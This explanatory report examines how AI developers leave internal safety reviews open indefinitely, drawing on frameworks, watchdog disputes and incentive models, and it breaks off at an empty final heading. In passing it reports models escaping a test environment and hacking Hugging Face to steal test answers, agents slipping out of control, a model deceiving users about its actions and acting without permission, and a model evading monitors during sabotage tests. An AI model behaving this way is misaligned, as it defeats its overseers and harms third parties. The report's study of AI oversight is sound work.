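# How to keep internal AI safety reviews from being put off indefinitely

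## What it means to defer a safety review

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available, able to write software, answer questions in most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Legislators mostly define the category by the computing power used in training, which a company can estimate before it knows what the finished model will be able to do. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic AI risks, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training and reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

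AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decide for themselves whether the results are acceptable. A safety review is that assessment. It starts with the event that makes it due and ends with a recorded decision. That decision may never come, and a review can stay open for months while the model answers customers or writes code inside the company. A developer that leaves a review open like this, with no binding end date, has deferred it indefinitely.

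### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven more companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve documents. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Only seven of the twelve state an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing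 through better prompts, extra tools or further training, a practice called elicitation.

A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that only its own staff use. A model's launch date sets a deadline for its system card, but a model that stays inside the company has no launch date to set a deadline for its review.

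### How a review runs

A review becomes due when a trigger occurs, usually a planned release. Other triggers are a set amount of training compute, a material change to the model, or a set date. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary EU code for the most advanced models, leaves signatories to choose suitable trigger points for their lighter tests. Its examples include time, training compute, stage of development and who has access.

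Testing comes next, and its core is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than whether it works as intended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a sequence that starts with automated tests. These tests are proxies for the real danger, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Some of the tests can also help show that a model hasn't reached it. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, so OpenAI also considers slower and more expensive evidence, including experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, input from outside consultants, and third-party evaluations. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

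Somebody then has to draw a conclusion from the evidence. OpenAI calls this step "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it probably can't be mechanical, because the tests only approximate the danger. The EU code asks signatories to build in a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process of identifying risks, analysing capabilities, and then explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable.

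Senior management makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Companies then publish a system card or, if they have signed the EU code, submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office.

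OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the advisory group's options, which range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation. More testing is often the right choice, but it keeps the review open, and the group can ask for it more than once.

### Who decides that a review is due, and done

In most of these steps the developer chooses what triggers a review, or at least interprets the trigger. Anthropic, for instance, promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed in public. If it makes that determination late, the deadline moves back too. Separately from its full assessments, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points.

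The same company then runs the tests and judges the results. This is partly unavoidable, because thorough testing requires access that outsiders rarely have. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the EU code expects evaluators to have a version of the model with minimal guardrails and at least twenty business days before release. The code also tells signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. It guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. California's legislators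 removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from their bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Four sets of public rules now sit on top of the companies' own:

- SB 53, California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the first day of 2027, is similar, but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, as Kodama and Chen summarise it.
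- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
- The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers risk reviews.

### The definition

Indefinite deferral means leaving a due review unfinished, with no enforceable end date, while the activity it concerns goes on.

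A review is "due" once a trigger has occurred. A developer can't defer a review that no rule calls for, and if a rule ought to call for it, the problem is the trigger. A review is "unfinished" until someone records a decision on whether the risks are acceptable, even if the test results are in. An end date that a project manager can move at will isn't enforceable. By contrast, the European Commission's code sets a limit on postponing paperwork. A signatory may submit its Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

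A safety review counts as deferred regardless of motive. An overworked test team and managers who would rather not know can both leave a review unfinished.

Several other things look like deferral from outside, including skipping a review. Suppose a company's framework requires a biological-weapons review before any new model goes on sale. The company skips the review if it sells the model with no intention of doing one, and anyone who asks to see the result will discover the breach. Deferral is harder to prove because the company can always reply that the work is in progress.

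In a waiver, by contrast, someone with the authority to do so decides that a model doesn't need the review and writes down why. Critics can then challenge the decision if they think it is a bad one. The EU code has standing exemptions of roughly this kind. For example, a signatory can skip its six-monthly update of a Model Report if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

The company might also finish a review on time that covers too little. Suppose it tests the model only as a chatbot, but customers will connect it to laboratory software. If the framework required a review of the laboratory use, that review is still outstanding, and the company may be deferring it despite having a finished document. This is probably the hardest of these distinctions to apply, because people can cite the finished part as evidence that the whole review was done.

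A company may also complete a review on time but keep the result to itself. A deadline would not solve this problem, but disclosing the result would.

Finally, the company might keep the model off the market until the review is over. Frameworks are meant to ensure this. Signatories of the EU code agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The delay costs the company money, so it has a strong reason to finish the review.

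### Four invented cases

A developer finishes training a model. Its cybersecurity testers want more time, management sets no deadline, and only the testers can use the model until they are done. The delay is open-ended, but the review has not been deferred, because the use it concerns hasn't begun. The model could still be stolen, and SB 53 counts storage among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, but that risk calls for a separate review of the company's security. If a manager lets the company's programmers use the model for everyday work before the testers finish, the review has been deferred.

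Suppose a developer gives a new model to all its engineers in January, plans a public release for September and schedules the safety review for August. For seven months the model writes code, some of it for its own successor. Whether the review has been deferred depends on when it was due. If the developer's framework makes wide internal use a trigger, the review has been overdue since January, and the August date will slip whenever the release does. If only a release triggers a review, the developer has followed its own rules, but the trigger is too narrow. SB 53 leans towards counting internal use, since it requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", although it doesn't define "extensively". OpenAI's framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting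 around oversight.

In the third case, tests on a model already on sale give mixed results. The team marks the file "inconclusive" and closes it, and nobody schedules more tests. This is deferral, because the model stays on sale and the review hasn't settled whether the risk is acceptable. The developer could have settled that without better evidence, by deciding to act as if the risk were real because it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI has at times treated a model as past a threshold for this reason, and in August 2026 it announced such a finding about an upcoming model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

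The last and most awkward case is a danger that no one has a convincing way to test for. For example, a developer's framework might list large-scale manipulation of voters as a danger to assess before release. The developer releases the model anyway, and a year later the entry still reads "method under development". This is also deferral, because the missing test explains the delay but doesn't complete the review. The developer needs to make a decision without waiting for the test, either by restricting the model or by accepting the risk and giving reasons based on other evidence. In its framework, OpenAI takes this sort of position on manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. People can reasonably disagree about whether that settles the review or gives a good reason for leaving it open. If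 nobody had thought of the danger, there would be no deferral, because no review would be due.

### Why continued use is the problem

In all four cases the answer depended partly on whether the model was in use. A review is meant to inform the decision whether to go ahead. Once the model is in use, the company has in effect made that decision, though nobody has signed off on it. The company already has the benefit of the model, so finishing the review can only confirm the status quo or disturb it. People outside the company can't easily tell a review that is still open from one that went well.

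The model also changes while the review waits. The EU code lists further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. A review that takes a year may end up assessing a model that nobody uses any more. Delay may matter even more when the developer uses the model internally. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI to be greatest with systems that large AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about their own safety.

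Three safeguards address different parts of this problem. An internal register that lists each open review's owner, start date, due date and any extensions deals with reviews that are forgotten because nobody in the company is responsible for them. A completion deadline, the latest date by which a review must end in a recorded decision, deals with reviews that everyone knows about but nobody has to finish. Notice to a regulator, such as an interim report explaining what is late and when it will be finished, deals with cases where a company misses its own deadline and nobody outside knows.

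## Documented delays and unfinished reviews at AI developers

AI developers don't publish lists of their open safety reviews. The known cases come mostly from outsiders who compare what a company promised with what it later published. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, does much of this work. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 come closest to indefinite deferral, but whether each one fits the definition is debatable.

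### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing test for autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence the model was this capable. It applied the rating as a precaution because the model had reached the preset scores on all three of its hacking tests, so it couldn't rule the capability out. On the most realistic test, breaking into simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

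A High rating is supposed to bring several protections. One of them covers heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, in case the model deceives them, hides what it can do or sabotages their research. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal use would need. (A Safeguards Report is the internal document that sets out why a model's protections are good enough.)

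OpenAI said it didn't owe such a report yet. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but it also had no robust way to test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

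The Midas Project alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and with it California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the exchange for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the model had been through its full testing and governance process and the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

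The evidence in OpenAI's own system card is mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI wrote that the simulated break-ins suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The outside evaluator Apollo Research gave the model 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model. Apollo warned that gains like these may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. However, Apollo's tasks were short and told the model to commit sabotage, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. Persisting at a hacking exercise for a day also falls some way short of running a secret campaign inside a company.

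OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed the model wasn't autonomous even though it couldn't properly test for this. OpenAI would probably answer that it had stronger signs of hacking ability than of autonomy, which is fair, but the lack of a proper test still counted in the model's favour.

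Whether this was deferral depends on how the disputed sentence in the framework is read. If OpenAI's reading is right, the report on internal use wasn't due, and the Safety Advisory Group had settled the autonomy question on the evidence available. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the report was due in February and was deferred indefinitely. OpenAI said it was "accelerating work" on the missing pieces but gave no date, and its staff kept using the model. Of the four, this is the clearest candidate for indefinite deferral.

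In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His point is strong for the July models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

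Fortune also asked OpenAI whether the July models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A spokesperson said that a thorough review was under way and that OpenAI would publish a technical report once it was complete, but gave no completion date.

By mid-August, OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of Astra's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously". That fits the reading OpenAI had defended in February. But both readings lead to the same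 result for Astra, so outsiders never got a ruling on the February dispute.

### The unpublished risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these risks. A model in the top tier for loss of control would outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and evade monitoring in ways that nobody could reliably detect.

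OpenAI released three models in the following months: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that none of their system cards assigned a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted three violations of SB 53. Its main complaint was about loss of control, because the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied to these models, has no such category. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Fortune story, adds the watchdog's argument that without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra's safeguards are the ones the company's own rules require.

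OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks and said the newer document explains how those practices align with particular regulations. The response did not directly address the missing tiers.

The framework gives OpenAI more room than the allegation suggests. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to publish the tier itself. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and lists none for manipulation, so a missing tier there is not surprising. However, the framework also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. If it did that for Astra, someone at the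 company should be able to say which tier the model is in.

OpenAI did publish useful evidence about the risk of losing control of Astra. The Astra card reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discloses that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. But these results don't show what OpenAI concluded about the risk under the May framework.

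Three explanations fit these facts. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, in which case the review is finished and the problem is a lack of disclosure. It may have decided that its other framework already served the same purpose, which would be something like a waiver. Or it may have left the tiers unassigned while the models were on sale, which would be deferral. The published documents don't show which explanation is correct, but a single dated internal record could.

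### What California has done

In February a representative of California's Attorney General told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Attorney General has since acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the press has not reported any action over the Midas Project's complaints.

On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all documents relating to the intrusion, and said the company might have violated state and federal law. California then opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena, and it sued on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The article lists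 no claim under SB 53, but the suit overlaps with that law in substance because the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing.

The Attorney General's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims, so the first public test of whether SB 53 makes a company finish the reviews it promised is still to come.

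### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An increase of more than 50 points looks material in the ordinary sense of the word.

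In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, a vice-president of the watchdog the Midas Project, recounts what happened next. When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the equivalent of a system card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that users had the unannounced model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

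That inference is plausible but unproven. A mode that lets a model work longer on each question can raise its scores a lot without changing the underlying model. Google would still need a new review even if the underlying model were the same, because people who want to misuse the model could use the stronger mode too.

Google's two answers also lead to different verdicts. If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, as it says, then it completed a review and kept the results to itself. If it relied on the old evaluation alone, the review it finished covered too little, and it had yet to review the new abilities. In that case, it put off the review for about a week, until the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card appeared, assuming that the card covered the same system. No rule limited the delay to a week, and it ended only when Google was ready to launch the next model.

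### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a more complete version in August 2025. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, and Gallagher both say the framework was late, but they count from different deadlines. Çelebi, citing the Midas Project, uses 10 May 2025, the deadline xAI set for itself after releasing the draft. Gallagher says the August version came six months after the deadline for the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

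Both can be right, because there were two deadlines. Companies that signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. (Çelebi's article mistakenly dates the Seoul summit to February 2025.) xAI met that deadline only if a draft counts. Gallagher says the draft was largely placeholders. It didn't explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, and it applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", so it wouldn't have triggered a review of any model xAI was then selling. The fairest summary is that xAI missed the Seoul deadline in substance, then missed its own replacement deadline by about three months.

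No xAI rule made a safety review due until August, so this wasn't a deferral. It may have been worse in practice, because outsiders had no overdue review to point to.

xAI's August framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, tracked the breach, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* in The Information. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that honesty may matter more in a model that acts on its own in someone's codebase than in a chatbot.

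xAI had finished the MASK test and the result was public, so when it released a model that exceeded the company's limit, the breach was easy to spot within weeks. The dispute is over an exemption that xAI appears to have claimed after the fact. If xAI had left the test "in progress", outsiders would have had much less evidence.

xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The Midas Project argued that the company might have broken California law because transparency reporting was missing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

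### A review that ended in a decision

In September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it wouldn't release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. However, it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this improvement and the problems.

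This is the clearest completed review among the cases here. OpenAI tested the model against a standard, found that it fell short in two named ways, made a decision and announced it. The decision followed the rule that a model stays off the market until its review is over. OpenAI hasn't discarded the model altogether, since it hoped to train later versions from the same base.

The decision was also comparatively easy. The public already had GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade, and customers lost nothing they were using. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it on television as part of the normal course of business. Users would have noticed the problems, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act as well as a safety one. Withdrawing a model already on sale, on inconclusive evidence about a rare danger, would be a harder decision.

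By November OpenAI was treating the episode as an example of its general approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. It also says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to the public. If OpenAI applies this consistently, it leaves much less room to put off reviews during internal use, because a model can't advance until its review is finished. The post mentions no time limit for either review, but this requirement makes one less necessary.

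### What developers have admitted

OpenAI's own documents contain some of the best evidence that evaluations have lagged behind use. In its February system card, OpenAI acknowledged both the missing autonomy test and the inadequate monitoring. It wrote in the Astra card that it had "instituted new blocking alignment evaluations" before wide internal use, meaning that a model must pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before most staff can use it. Since these tests were new, earlier models had presumably reached staff without having to pass them. OpenAI also said that it paused noncompliant work with Astra models until it could bring that work into line with its new safeguards, so some of the work had evidently started before the safeguards were in place.

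Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment. It clarified how the tests related to the model's training and added more on their limitations, including that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves some credit for logging the revision, but corrections like this suggest that a launch date can force a developer to publish a document before its analysis is settled.

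International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to the state that agents slipped out of its control more than 80 times in testing. This is OpenAI's own count, and it doesn't measure confirmed cyberattacks or late reviews. But it does show that a company can hold a long internal list of safety problems that outsiders learn about only when a state demands answers.

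### How far the record can be trusted

The Midas Project raised the first three allegations and supplied the May deadline in the fourth. It campaigns for stricter rules, and Gallagher's article ends by arguing for independent standards, so the group has a reason to read company promises strictly. This matters more for some allegations than others. The quotations in the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation match OpenAI's system card, which anyone can check. The allegation about risk tiers looks weaker after reading the framework, but it still has some basis. The Deep Think allegation deserves the least weight because it rests on the group's own account of its exchange with Google.

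Comparing promises with publications works best on developers that make specific promises and publish a lot, which probably explains some of OpenAI's prominence here. Vague commitments leave a watchdog little to compare, and a developer can't break a commitment it has already withdrawn. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. These four cases are therefore almost no evidence of how common deferral is or which company does it most.

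In all of these cases, something public was also missing, such as a report, a tier, an evaluation or a framework. When a review of a model that only staff use is unfinished, nothing public is missing. The best evidence about those reviews will probably come from people with the legal power to ask for it, and the California suit may be the first time a court sees a developer's internal safety records.

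## Why a developer may prefer an unfinished review

Rules meant to make AI developers act on danger can give them a reason not to look for it. Under safety frameworks, and increasingly under the law, a bad review result can oblige a developer to add safeguards, inform a regulator or delay a launch. These duties usually start only when someone records the result, so leaving the review open can save the developer far more than the cost of the tests.

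### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer controls when testing starts and when it ends.
2. The expensive duties start when the developer finds a danger, even if the danger was there all along.
3. Finding a danger costs the developer more than it expects to lose by leaving the danger alone.
4. A clean result is worth little to the developer.
5. The developer pays no penalty for being late.

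If all five are true, a developer that considers only its own interests will leave the review open. A manager only has to notice that finishing the review might harm the developer and that delaying it another month won't. This can happen without anyone lying or even suspecting that the AI model is dangerous.

The premises won't all hold at every company. Staff may care about the harm itself, and a good safety record can benefit the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after hearing this from people who had turned them down.

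### What the economics shows

The closest formal analysis, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), is about ordinary consumer products. In its model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know at first how much harm it does. A firm can pay to learn the exact figure and can prove it to buyers. Buyers know the range of likely harms and bear the harm themselves, so they pay less for a product they think is dangerous. They can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested its product.

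A firm that tests must reveal the result if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, it reveals a good result and withholds a bad one. Buyers are suspicious of firms that disclose nothing, but some of those firms haven't tested, so buyers can't tell which ones are withholding a bad result.

More firms test when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that tests can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because buyers suspect it of hiding something. Buyers hear less bad news but more good news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition for when each one is.

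This result is milder than the conclusion of the five-premise argument. Mandatory disclosure reduces testing, but information can still be valuable to the firm because a good result raises the price that buyers will pay. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, nine buyers in ten value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and production costs nothing. Without a test, buyers expect a harm of 4.4, so the firm charges 0.6 and sells to everyone. If a test shows a harm of 4, the firm can charge 1 and still sell to everyone. If it shows 6, only the buyers who value the product at 7 will pay 1, and the firm earns 0.1 per potential buyer. The firm's average profit after a test is 0.82 per potential buyer, so the test is worth 0.22 even though the firm must publish the result.

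If firms must compensate buyers for all harm, buyers no longer care about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If firms must compensate buyers only when they were careless, careful firms pay nothing and the original problem remains.

### Where AI differs

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the buyers are also the victims. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so customers have less reason to pay extra for a model that has passed its biological-weapons tests. When only the company's own staff use a model, there are no buyers. A clean result therefore earns an AI developer less than it earns the firms in that analysis, and the developer's incentive to test is probably weaker. Full compensation isn't realistic either, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

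In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms also pay to learn a single accurate number. AI developers get evidence that can support conflicting conclusions, and they learn a good deal informally while a review is open because their staff use the AI system every day. A developer that has "not tested" may therefore know nothing about a problem, have a strong suspicion that nobody has written down, or be anywhere in between.

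Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can at least sometimes find out, through means such as subpoenas and testimony under oath, whether a firm has the information it should disclose. A register of open reviews would help by showing an investigator which questions the company had started to ask.

The biggest difference is that their firms only have to disclose what they find. Under a safety framework, a developer is also supposed to act on its findings, which can cost much more.

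### A worked example

Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a danger. If it finds one, safeguards and delay cost the developer $100 million. An untreated danger costs it $40 million on average, in lawsuits and lost customers. Testing then has an expected cost of $32 million (2 + 0.3 × 100), while deferring has an expected cost of $12 million (0.3 × 40), so the developer defers.

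The 40 is the developer's own loss. If an untreated danger would cause the world a loss of 1,000, deferring the review gives the world an expected loss of 300, but the developer still prefers to defer.

Even if running the test involved no loss, the developer would still defer, because the expected loss would be 30 from testing and 12 from deferring. Stronger suspicion doesn't help either. If the developer is 90% sure that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 92 from testing and 36 from deferring. At the original 30%, the loss from an untreated danger would have to rise from 40 to about 107 before testing became the better choice.

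A presumption when overdue works better because it requires a developer that misses its deadline to act as if it had found the danger. The developer's expected loss is then 100 if it defers and still 32 if it tests, so it tests. It would test even if it were 90% sure of bad news, because testing is its only chance of avoiding the loss of 100.

But the developer still has no reason to test thoroughly. A test that is certain to miss the danger costs the developer 2, plus an expected loss of 12 from leaving the danger untreated.

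| What the developer does | Cost if lateness is free | Cost if an overdue review counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests properly | 32 | 32 |
| Leaves the review open | 12 | 100 |
| Runs a test that can't find the danger | 14 | 14 |

A test that catches the danger half the time costs the developer 23, so the developer's cost rises as the test improves. Reversing this would take a penalty of more than 60 for each danger the developer missed, and a larger one if missed dangers often went unnoticed.

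Regulators could specify the tests themselves, but this is difficult even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy is the best-documented case of a review under pressure because its findings could trigger heavy restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) matched each capability threshold with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, much like the presumption in the example. If Anthropic then couldn't put the safeguards or an adequate substitute in place, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause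 training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to rarely need its strongest restrictions.

At first the policy worked roughly as intended. Anthropic (2026) says it found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that it applied the stronger safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards it called ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons. The company could afford these filters, and it says the policy pushed it to build them.

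The next set of safeguards looked much harder because it would have had to protect models against theft by government hackers. Anthropic came to think that this might be impossible for one company alone. Holden Karnofsky, who GovAI says led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, saw no plausible way to put these safeguards in place in time except by pausing, perhaps for years.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. In the risk assessments, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the pressure gone.

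He had pushed for the new policy for about a year and was defending it, so he isn't a neutral witness. His admission is more believable, though, because it reflects badly on his own employer. He describes pressure on the conclusion rather than on the timetable, but leaving the review unfinished would have relieved the same pressure.

One of these decisions at Anthropic was close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its public log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

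### What version 3.0 changed

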